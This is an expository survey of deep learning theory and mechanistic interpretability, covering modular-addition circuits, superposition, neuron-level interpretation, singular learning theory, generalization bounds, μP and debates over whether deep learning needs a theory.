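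The lack of a good model of natural data is a different kind of obstacle, because no known result rules one out. Theorists have already used the random hierarchy model to explain why depth and feature learning help on one kind of structured data. Equations for nonlinear layers that learn together also look like unfinished work, since theorists keep solving new special cases. So do benchmark forecasts and the theory of reinforcement learning, where partial results don't yet cover realistic training. It is less clear whether large networks have short, useful descriptions once their stored facts are set aside. Roberts, and separately Krakauer and colleagues, explain what such a description would have to achieve, but neither source proves that one exists or that none does.

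A better understanding of data and training would mostly help explain why networks in general do well on new inputs. Batterman and Woodward separate that problem from explaining why a particular network makes the decisions it does, and they doubt that solving one would automatically solve the other. Different training runs can produce different functions, so to explain one network's decisions we have to start from that network's weights.

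## Attempts to describe a single trained network completely

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover a network's procedure from its weights, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They have come closest to a complete account with small networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

### Addition as rotation

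A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. These add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, the position of 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed that a small transformer had learned to add numbers by adding turns around a dial. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It used five dials, each with a different whole number $k$, and on each dial an increase of 1 is $k/113$ of a turn. With $k=14$, the number 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn and 30 at 81/113. Together these make a full turn plus 12/113, which is the position of 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113.

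The network represents each position by its cosine and sine. Its attention and neurons combine them using the identity $\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v$ and its counterpart for sines. The last layer then gives every possible answer $c$ approximately the score

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of dial $k$. All the cosines equal 1 at the right answer. A single dial would give the closest wrong answer 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network's dials were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

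Nanda and colleagues found these five frequencies throughout the network. The map from neurons to scores relied almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variation across all 1.4 million scores.

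They also altered the network. Deleting all the other frequencies from the scores lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. These interventions are stronger evidence than the patterns alone, because they show that the network depends on the five dials. Even so, 5% of the variation in the scores and 79 of the neurons don't fit the account well.

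Knowing the algorithm also helped explain grokking, in which a network suddenly does well on new inputs long after it has memorized its training examples. This network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and memorized them within about 1,400 passes through the data. Between then and about pass 9,400, it gradually developed the rotation method while the test loss hardly changed. The test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when this would happen.

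### Other runs, other algorithms

Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that networks with constant attention, which can't easily multiply their inputs, average them instead.

On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is at an angle of 15 degrees, and the midpoint of 4 and 9 is at 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 on the dial lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can determine the answer from the line. The lines for different sums divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza, which gave the algorithm its name. The algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, because both pairs have their midpoint at the centre although their sums are different. Using several dials compensates for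 this. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single dial, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three dials.

Perfect accuracy doesn't reveal a network's procedure, even in a task as simple as addition. Zhong and colleagues found that strengthening the attention switched networks from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the other solutions largely unexplained.

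Whether two procedures count as different depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks that look different in detail use the same abstract algorithm.

How simple a description is also depends on the choice of variables. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) wrote each number as a power of a fixed base and replaced it by the exponent. Modulo 7, for example, $3^2$ is 2 and $3^3$ is 6, so $2\times6$ is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and in terms of exponents the network uses only a few frequencies, as networks trained on addition do.

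### Why these features form

Reverse engineering shows what a network learned, but not why training produced that solution. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derived the single-frequency neurons from a preference for wide margins. They studied a network trained on every possible pair of inputs, with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. If the network has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, where $p$ is the modulus, every solution with the largest possible margin for a given size of weights has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency in at least one neuron. Other exact solutions exist, but their margins are smaller.

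The theorem describes the best solution under one particular measure of weight size, but doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches it. That solution also doesn't match the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used five of the 56 available frequencies.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network trains when its weights start very small. A neuron with tiny weights hardly affects the output, so each one changes independently, in the direction that best matches the network's remaining error. Eventually one grows large enough to affect the output noticeably. The large neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling, and the process repeats with the remaining error. The loss therefore falls in steps, as it does in deep linear networks.

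To apply this to modular addition, they encoded each number as a rotated copy of a fixed pattern. The theory predicts that the network learns the pattern's frequencies from strongest to weakest, and it did so in an experiment with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory's lower limit on the time needed to learn each wave grows with the inverse cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength multiplies the limit by about eight.

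In the usual encoding, all frequencies are equally strong, so the random starting weights determine which one each neuron learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each neuron starts as a mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out large and well aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows exponentially faster than the rest. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel when the network sums their outputs.

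Together, these results explain which algorithm a network learns for one small task and how the network comes to learn it. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, mostly using squared activations. Kunin and colleagues also assume that neurons become active in groups, and they have not proved in general that their two-step description matches gradient descent.

### Features, circuits and superposition

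Researchers cannot list all the possible inputs to a language model, and they do not know which formula to look for. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as first identifying features, the interpretable building blocks of a model's computation. A feature might be active when the text is in French, or when the next word should rhyme. The second step is to work out circuits, the processes by which features interact to produce an output.

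Individual neurons seemed unsuitable as features because many responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For instance, two neurons can store five features as directions 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read $-0.81$, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies the active feature. If the first and third features are active together, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

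To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions from a long list. In one early case, this split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

These methods account for only part of a language model's computation. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers replaced part of a small language model with learned features, and the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. When they traced circuits in a larger model, they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, and some of what the researchers saw could be an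 artifact of their tools.

A convincing explanation can also be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. They compare this to a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against. Nanda and colleagues could compare a formula with every score their network produced, but a typical finding about a language model is a labelled diagram for one prompt, which gives no numerical prediction about the next prompt.

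Researchers don't yet agree on what counts as a circuit. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) regards this as the main problem. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, towards work more immediately useful for safety.

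### The return to single neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features.

In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers had misread the main examples of superposition. Cammarata had earlier helped to establish the case for superposition. In an older image network, the last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of its neurons were easy to interpret. Neurons with several roles had mostly started with one role and gained related ones. For example, a neuron that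 detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata treated each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two poles, one for its positive outputs and one for its negative outputs. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on how one job is defined.

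*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

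A network's whole computation can be large even when each neuron has a clear role. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs for each token. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active experts of each layer raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders can't check whether the techniques work on commercial models with unpublished architectures.

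Neurons are already part of the network, so researchers who use them as the basic unit don't have to train a second model that might leave something out or add something that isn't there. Neurons also seem good enough for some practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to steer models about as well as trained methods did, although classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text.

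But a list of labelled neurons doesn't yet explain a network. In the modular-addition network, most neurons had one frequency each, and the algorithm became clear only when Nanda and colleagues worked out how the frequencies combined. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even the 2% to 4% of poles left unexplained would number around 100,000. Simon and colleagues think a theory of learning shouldn't try to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world.

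### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which defines a network's effective complexity by measuring how many parameter settings give nearly the same function. It does not address what the network's parts mean.

The theory describes Bayesian inference. Start with a prior probability distribution over parameters, and multiply the density at each setting by $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average logarithmic loss on $n$ examples. After rescaling, this gives the posterior distribution. The free energy $F$ of a region is minus the logarithm of its total before rescaling, so regions with low free energy are the most probable. For large $n$,

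$$F\approx nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is now the lowest loss in the region and $\lambda$ is its learning coefficient. To find $\lambda$, measure the volume of settings whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume falls roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$. If every parameter has to take one exact value, and the loss rises quadratically around it, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Networks are called singular because many settings can give the same function, and $\lambda$ can then be much smaller.

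The network $f(x)=a\tanh(wx)$ has two parameters. It outputs zero everywhere if either $a=0$ or $w=0$, whatever the value of the other parameter. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 shrinks the allowed area about tenfold, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. To output $\tanh(x)$, both parameters have to be close to 1 (or both close to $-1$). The allowed area then shrinks a hundredfold, so $\lambda=1$. The network is therefore effectively simpler when it outputs zero than when it outputs $\tanh(x)$.

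Suppose the data contain a weak signal, so that using both parameters lowers the loss by 0.001 compared with the zero function. With 1,000 examples, this lowers the first term of the free energy by 1 but raises the second by 3.5, so the posterior favours the zero function. With 10,000 examples, the first term falls by 10 and the second rises by 4.6, so the posterior favours the better fit. The posterior switches at about 4,200 examples. A Bayesian learner can therefore move abruptly from a simple solution to a more complex one as data accumulate.

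Researchers can't calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by adding noise to the trained weights while a restoring force keeps them nearby. The estimate is $n/\ln n$ times the average rise in loss, where $n$ is the number of examples. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.0138 gives a $\lambda$ of about 1,000. The method has given accurate results for deep linear networks, whose true $\lambda$ is known.

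Einar Urdshals and colleagues applied it to the Pythia language models in 2025. Their estimates of $\lambda$ closely followed how far they could compress the models, for example by rounding the weights. This fits the theory, because $\lambda\ln n$ is roughly the number of nats needed to specify the parameters precisely enough for $n$ examples. It also connects $\lambda$ to the description-length bounds, although an estimate of $\lambda$ does not by itself guarantee anything about test error.

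Critics object that gradient descent, which developers use to train networks, follows one path and doesn't sample from a posterior. For the loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-3)^2$, gradient descent that starts at zero stays there, while a Bayesian learner with enough data gives that point almost no probability. Some defenders acknowledge this difference but expect that posterior probabilities determine much of where gradient descent tends to go, though they have not yet proved it.

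A second objection is that the formula leaves out smaller terms, which may matter at realistic values of $n$. If these terms made the better fit in the example ten times as probable, the switch would come at about 1,300 examples instead of 4,200. Defenders reply that experiments have to show when the approximation holds. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked $\lambda$ while training a language model with about three million parameters. Changes in $\lambda$ divided training into stages that largely matched changes in the model's behaviour. This supports $\lambda$ as a useful measurement, but it doesn't show that the two leading terms determine which solution training finds.

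The theory also doesn't explain why solutions with low $\lambda$ should be good. It shows that a Bayesian learner with a very large model can generalize if a simple setting of the network's parameters fits the data, but whether such a setting exists again depends on the data.

Two networks with the same $\lambda$ can compute different functions, so $\lambda$ can't replace a description of the mechanism. It may still help researchers choose which parts of a network to study. In 2024, George Wang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ separately for each attention head in a small language model, and the estimates followed different curves during training for heads with different roles.

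## What theorists and practitioners conclude from the same results

Theorists and practitioners mostly accept the same theorems and experiments, but they disagree about whether deep learning needs a theory, which theories have failed, and what a successful one would have to do.

### Success without a theory

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of Berkeley received the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper on kernel methods. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). He complained that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares this situation with cryptography before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory.

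Facebook's Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. In machine learning, he wrote, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks often worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He likened keeping to methods that have a theory to looking for lost keys under a street light.

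In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that quick trial and error is valuable and that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experienced model builders already knew. The two disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests, since both wanted better understanding, but LeCun thought it dangerous to criticize a successful field for not having it yet.

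Thomas Krendl Gilbert, quoted in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, objects to the historical analogy because engineers built telescopes and dams on natural science that they already understood. This is true of modern dams, but not of early steam engines or batteries. In CBMM's panel discussion *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), Tomaso Poggio of MIT gave the example of Alessandro Volta, who published the first battery in 1800 without knowing what electricity was. Telegraphs, generators and motors followed. James Clerk Maxwell's theory came about 60 years after the battery and led to radio.

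These cases show that a technology can do well for decades without a theory, but not that theory is unnecessary, since in each case the theory eventually contributed something that tinkering had not. According to thermodynamics, for instance, no engine running between 100 °C and 20 °C can turn more than about 21% of its heat into work. Without knowing this limit, inventors could improve an engine by trial and error but couldn't tell how much improvement was left. LeCun's list also includes only technologies that later acquired a theory, so it is little evidence of how likely deep learning is to get one, or how soon.

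In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind asks why people call deep learning alchemy but don't say the same of medicine, which also works with incomplete theories. One reason is that researchers often can't tell whether a network's behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the optimizer or the data. Another is that the features a network learns are hard to interpret. Nguyen adds that scaling has reduced the demand for explanations, because more data and compute usually improve a model whether or not anyone knows why. Developers rely on testing where other engineers would rely on theory.

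This works as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use. Nguyen's example of a failure is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass much more reliably than cows on a beach. Some theorists accept the trade-off. The subtitle of Kolter's talk *Is this really science?* (2024) describes it as a "lukewarm defense of alchemy". Five years earlier, Kolter and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had proved that uniform convergence can fail.

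### What the failure of classical bounds discredits

Recht, who shared Rahimi's award, also helped run the random-label experiment and has since become a sharp critic of generalization theory. His *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025) attacks the bias–variance tradeoff, which many textbooks use to explain why models should not be too large. Expected squared error is the sum of unavoidable noise, squared bias (how far the average prediction is from the truth) and variance (how much predictions differ between training sets). This identity always holds, but it doesn't require bias or variance to rise when the other falls, and both can be zero.

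Recht lists several standard lessons as "terrible advice", including that a model which fits its training data exactly won't generalize, that good test error requires regularization, and that evaluating too many models on one test set leads to overfitting. Recht recommends a simpler procedure, which is to collect as much data as possible, set some aside for testing, find many models that fit the rest exactly, and keep the one with the lowest test error.

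The lessons are false as universal laws, but some are still good advice in particular cases. Regularization added 18 percentage points to ImageNet accuracy in the random-label study, and in the simplest linear model of Hastie and colleagues, a well-chosen penalty beats an exact fit at every size. Recht's procedure also doesn't describe most large language models, because they don't fit their training text exactly.

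Classical theory also justifies the last step of the procedure. The trained models that a developer compares on a test set form a small, finite hypothesis class, so the counting bound works well for them, although it is useless for the class of all functions a network could compute. For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

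The bound assumes that the developer fixes the list before seeing any test results. In practice, people look at one score and then choose what to try next. A reader in an online discussion of *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* objected that enough rounds of this amount to fitting the test set. In a later essay quoted there, Recht answers that studies of real benchmarks found this kind of overfitting extremely hard to produce. The same studies found large drops in accuracy on new data that differed only slightly from the original. Recht therefore regards changed conditions as the main danger, as when a medical model fails because a hospital has replaced its X-ray machine.

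Recht has also tried to rebuild the theory. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, argue that nobody can verify, even in principle, that data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They derive bounds that don't mention probability at all. Let $\hat f_{\text{in}}$ be the smallest function that fits the training data exactly, and $\hat f_{\text{all}}$ the smallest that fits the training data and the new data together. For squared loss, and a suitable measure of size, the average loss of $\hat f_{\text{in}}$ on the new data is at most

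$$D^2\,\big(\|\hat f_{\text{all}}\|^2-\|\hat f_{\text{in}}\|^2\big).$$

The factor $D$ measures how much a function of size 1 can vary on the new inputs if it is zero on all the training inputs.

Suppose the functions are linear with two weights, and the only training example is the input $(1,0)$ with the label 3. The smallest weights that fit it exactly are $(3,0)$. On a new input $(0.6,\,0.8)$, they predict 1.8. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 10.24. The weights $(3,4)$ fit both examples, and their squared length is 25, which is 16 more than that of $(3,0)$. Since $D$ is 0.8, the bound is $0.64\times16=10.24$, which equals the squared error.

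The guarantee holds for any new data, including data from a new X-ray machine. But nobody can compute it before the new labels arrive without assuming how much larger the function would have to become. Raginsky and Recht suggest adding statistical assumptions here, at the end of the argument instead of the beginning. They acknowledge that some methods, including PAC-Bayes bounds, can't easily be recast this way. The theorem above covers smallest exact fits, such as kernel regression, so it doesn't explain networks that learn features.

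Others see less need to rebuild the theory. The online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) holds that fitting the training data exactly doesn't contradict anything learning theorists have proved, although its author is uneasy about how the results fit together. One of those results is a classical formula for how far training error understates a model's error on new labels for the same inputs. Suppose the noise in each label has variance $\sigma^2$. A model that fits the original labels exactly reproduces their noise, and the new labels contain fresh noise, so its expected squared error on them is $2\sigma^2$.

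That result is correct, but it is the same for every model that fits the training data exactly, good or bad. These models differ only on inputs outside the training data, which the formula leaves out. The classical theory was right here, but people used it to answer a different question from the one it was developed for.

Writers on LessWrong disagree about how much of the field these failures apply to. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* says the random-label experiment ended the optimism of 2016, but concedes that it left many theoretical approaches untouched. One commenter replied that newer approaches, such as mean-field theory, use other notions of generalization, so the failure of VC dimension was the failure of only one heuristic. Within days, the post's writer partly agreed in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The writer had thought that μP,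 the rules for transferring settings between network widths, was one brilliant person's invention, but found that it came from years of work on how signals pass through random networks. The writer now suggests this work to mathematically minded newcomers who ask what to study.

The writer did not retract the verdict on uniform convergence and PAC-Bayes. The evidence supports that verdict for bounds that cover every function a network could compute. But the verdict is too harsh on PAC-Bayes, because Dziugaite and Roy's bounds distinguished training on true labels from training on random ones. Wilson even considers PAC-Bayes sufficient to characterize the puzzling behaviour of large networks.

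### Whether μP shows that theory pays

Both sides treat μP as the best test of whether theory is useful. *Quick Paper Review* argues that developers could have found μP's rules by experiment or from a toy model. It also reports that the engineers its writer talked to had not found academic theory useful for large language models. Simon and colleagues reply that companies use μP in production-scale training. Published accounts of Falcon-H1 and Llama 4 support this claim, at least for those models or for close relatives of μP.

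Tuning could have found μP, but only if someone had known what to look for. The rules specify how the starting variance and learning rate change with width for each of three kinds of weights, which makes six exponents. Trying three values for each exponent gives 729 combinations. Many are equivalent, but each distinct one needs training runs at several widths. A large company could afford this search, but it would first need two ideas that came from the theory: that different layers need different exponents, and that the right combination would stop the best settings from shifting as networks get wider.

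The claim about toy models is stronger, because a few lines of algebra for a linear network with one hidden layer give most of the rules, though that calculation is itself theory. The remaining dispute is whether the much heavier mathematics of Tensor Programs was worth the effort. That mathematics established that the estimates carry over to deep nonlinear networks, and that every stable choice that doesn't stall training makes it either lazy or rich.

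In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, its writer compares this with toy models of superposition. That work used far simpler mathematics and led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production. If the comparison is fair, it favours the simple experiments and theorems that Rahimi asked for over elaborate ones.

μP is also only one success, which is a small sample. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the critic calls it perhaps the clearest application of modern theory and notes that some people consider it the only one. The critic also agrees with a commenter that μP by itself has little to do with safety.

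### Forecasts and explanations

Nguyen counts scaling laws among the few frameworks in deep learning that predict results far outside the range of the original experiments. An explanation must also support reasoning about what would happen if conditions were different.

A scaling law predicts only the effects of changing the quantities in its formula. A developer can use the three-term law to estimate the loss of a model with twice as many parameters, but not to predict what would happen if computer code replaced half of the training text, because the law's constants come from runs on the old mixture. The developer would have to train new models and fit new constants. A good forecast can substitute for an explanation when a developer is planning a large run, but often not when they are designing a new architecture or dataset.

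A long exchange in the comments under *The paper that killed deep learning theory* is about how much such partial knowledge is worth. One commenter asked readers to imagine physicists before the Second World War who want to know whether the sun will destroy the earth. They have rough heuristics, an almost exact theory of the hydrogen atom and a few useful limits, but none of these explains the sun. The commenter argued that it would have been a mistake to conclude that these physicists were on the wrong track.

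The critic answered that those physicists knew much more about the sun than theorists know about networks. They had identified hydrogen and helium from its spectrum. They knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, which pointed to the source of the sun's energy. They also had statistical relations between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars. Scaling laws resemble these relations, but deep learning has nothing comparable to the other two discoveries.

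The critic draws a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the sun was around 20 million years old. Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity or the equivalence of mass and energy, and further work with the same physics would not have corrected his answer. The two sides therefore disagree about whether present tools need more development or an essential idea is missing. Historical parallels can't settle this, since both situations have occurred.

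### What counts as success

Researchers also judge theories by different standards. Classical learning theorists want proofs that hold in the worst case, while Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case, even without rigorous proof. Each standard suits some purposes. An engineer certifying a bridge needs to know the heaviest load it could face, while one planning its toll booths needs to know the usual traffic.

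*Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* questions whether a generalization bound can explain anything, because a theorem makes no prediction that an experiment could refute. That is true of the theorem itself, but an experiment can refute the claim that the theorem explains what networks do. Nagarajan and Kolter tested such a claim and found that two prominent bounds rose with the amount of data while test error fell.

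Nguyen defends even loose bounds, arguing that they help explain why more data improves generalization. But a bound can fall as data is added even if the real error rises. For a million parameters, quadrupling the data from 50,000 to 200,000 examples halves the counting bound from 15 to 7.5, and both values are consistent with any error rate from 0 to 100%.

A related dispute is about explanations of facts already known. According to *Quick Paper Review*, such explanations are the main product of recent theory. They deserve less credit when the theorist could have adjusted the theory to fit any result. Several theories can produce a scaling exponent of 0.34 because each has an input that nobody has measured independently. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, used two measured properties of a collection of children's stories to predict an exponent of 0.185, and the measured exponent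 agreed. If exponents could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a random guess would fall within their margin of error (±0.013) less than 3% of the time. An earlier measurement of the exponent matters little if nobody used it to tune the theory.

Some theories have also predicted new effects. Work on signal propagation predicted that even a little dropout would limit how deep a network can be and still be trainable, and experiments confirmed this. The critic's complaint is therefore too general, although it fairly describes theories about why networks generalize.

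Practitioners have their own incentives. Nguyen points out that benchmarks turn performance into an explicit target, so researchers can compare and refine methods without explaining them. Small changes in the choice of benchmark tasks can change which method ranks first, and so can chance. Suppose a team tries 20 modifications that have no real effect, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 will appear about 0.9 percentage points better than the original. According to Nguyen, most successful results come from this kind of exploration, and few come from testing a prediction made in advance.

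Evidence about what researchers in general believe is mostly anecdotal. *Quick Paper Review* describes pessimism about theory among academics, safety researchers and people who build AI systems. At the 2020 panel, the learning theorist Lorenzo Rosasco was sure that theory matters for machine learning but unsure whether theories of deep learning were useful for deep learning. Rosasco's doubt is notable because CBMM had chosen speakers who were likely to favour theory, as the moderator admitted at the start. Rosasco remembered the years around 2005 as a golden age, when the methods people used were simple enough to analyse.

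### The learning-mechanics programme

Simon and colleagues make the most ambitious case for optimism. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. The name is an analogy with physics, since gradients move a network through the space of its parameters during training much as forces move objects through space. They want the theory to start from the basic equations of training, make quantitative predictions, and describe the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights together. They also want it to be intuitive, useful to engineers and explicit about where it fails.

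They present five kinds of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Evidence | Example from deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with exact solutions | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Infinite width | Infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws, Ohm's law |
| Theories of individual settings | Learning-rate rules, μP | Scaling analysis |
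| Behaviour common to many systems | Similar representations in different networks | Critical phenomena |

The first two rows contain proofs about simplified networks, the third mostly contains regularities that still need an explanation, and the evidence in the last depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Together they make it plausible that there will be more partial theories, but whether these will combine into a single theory remains open. Simon and colleagues list a general solvable model of deep nonlinear learning as the first of ten open problems, and they expect a theory of learning mechanics to solve all ten within a decade.

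They answer several objections in advance. They respond to the complaint that decades of effort have produced no theory by arguing that large networks are recent and unusually easy to measure, and that established sciences also took decades. They also expect the objection that theorists study toy models while companies build language models, and reply that a theory of one component can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. Their main example is the rules for learning rates.

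*Quick Paper Review* objects that even if the programme succeeded, it should not be called a theory of deep learning, because it doesn't try to recover the algorithm inside any particular network. Its writer later added, under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, that theorists had responded to the failures of the 2010s by lowering their ambitions until their results were uninteresting. The writer would still like much more investment in theory, and asks only that a new approach show either a clear new insight or striking experimental results.

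Simon and colleagues accept the limit and propose a division of labour. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals its psychology. They don't expect mathematics alone to capture meaning. Nobody can write down a formula that separates pictures of dogs from cats, which is why people train networks to do it. But theorists could give exact definitions of terms that interpretability researchers use loosely, such as "feature", and work out when a network's features correspond to directions in its hidden layers.

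There is one good example of such cooperation. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that adds numbers by rotation, and theorists then explained why training produces neurons with a single frequency. But that network performs one small mathematical task whose correct answers are all known, and the proposal is still mostly a hope for language models.

### A theory of data

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* instead takes the same results as a sign that the missing complexity is in the data, because theories of learning have become sophisticated and still explain little about the best language models. If the theory were worse, the commenter argues, it would be harder to tell where to look. The commenter compares learning theory to the study of single nerve cells, which doesn't explain thought but shows that the explanation must lie in how the cells are organized.

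The similar performance of different architectures supports this view. Simon and colleagues note that convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images when compute, data and training methods match. If very different networks learn much the same thing, the cause may be the data they are trained on.

The critic was not persuaded. The theory of 2016 was also sophisticated, and the random-label experiment had already shown that an explanation of generalization must refer to the data or to what the network learned from them. The data can't be the whole explanation, because not every system can generalize from them. In experiments on lazy training, the same architecture did much worse on the same images when it couldn't learn features.

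Simon and colleagues conclude that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from them. Few people would disagree, but the theory of data is less advanced, as the commenter's example shows. Writing Ruby code is obviously more similar to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled method for working that out given only a way to measure the loss on each task. Without such a method, it is hard to predict which abilities will improve when a developer trains a model on a new task.

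### When proofs become cheap

AI systems can now solve research-level mathematics problems, as Nguyen notes, and this changes the case for human work on theory. Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. *Quick Paper Review* calls this their weakest reply, mainly because its writer considers present theory less useful than they do.

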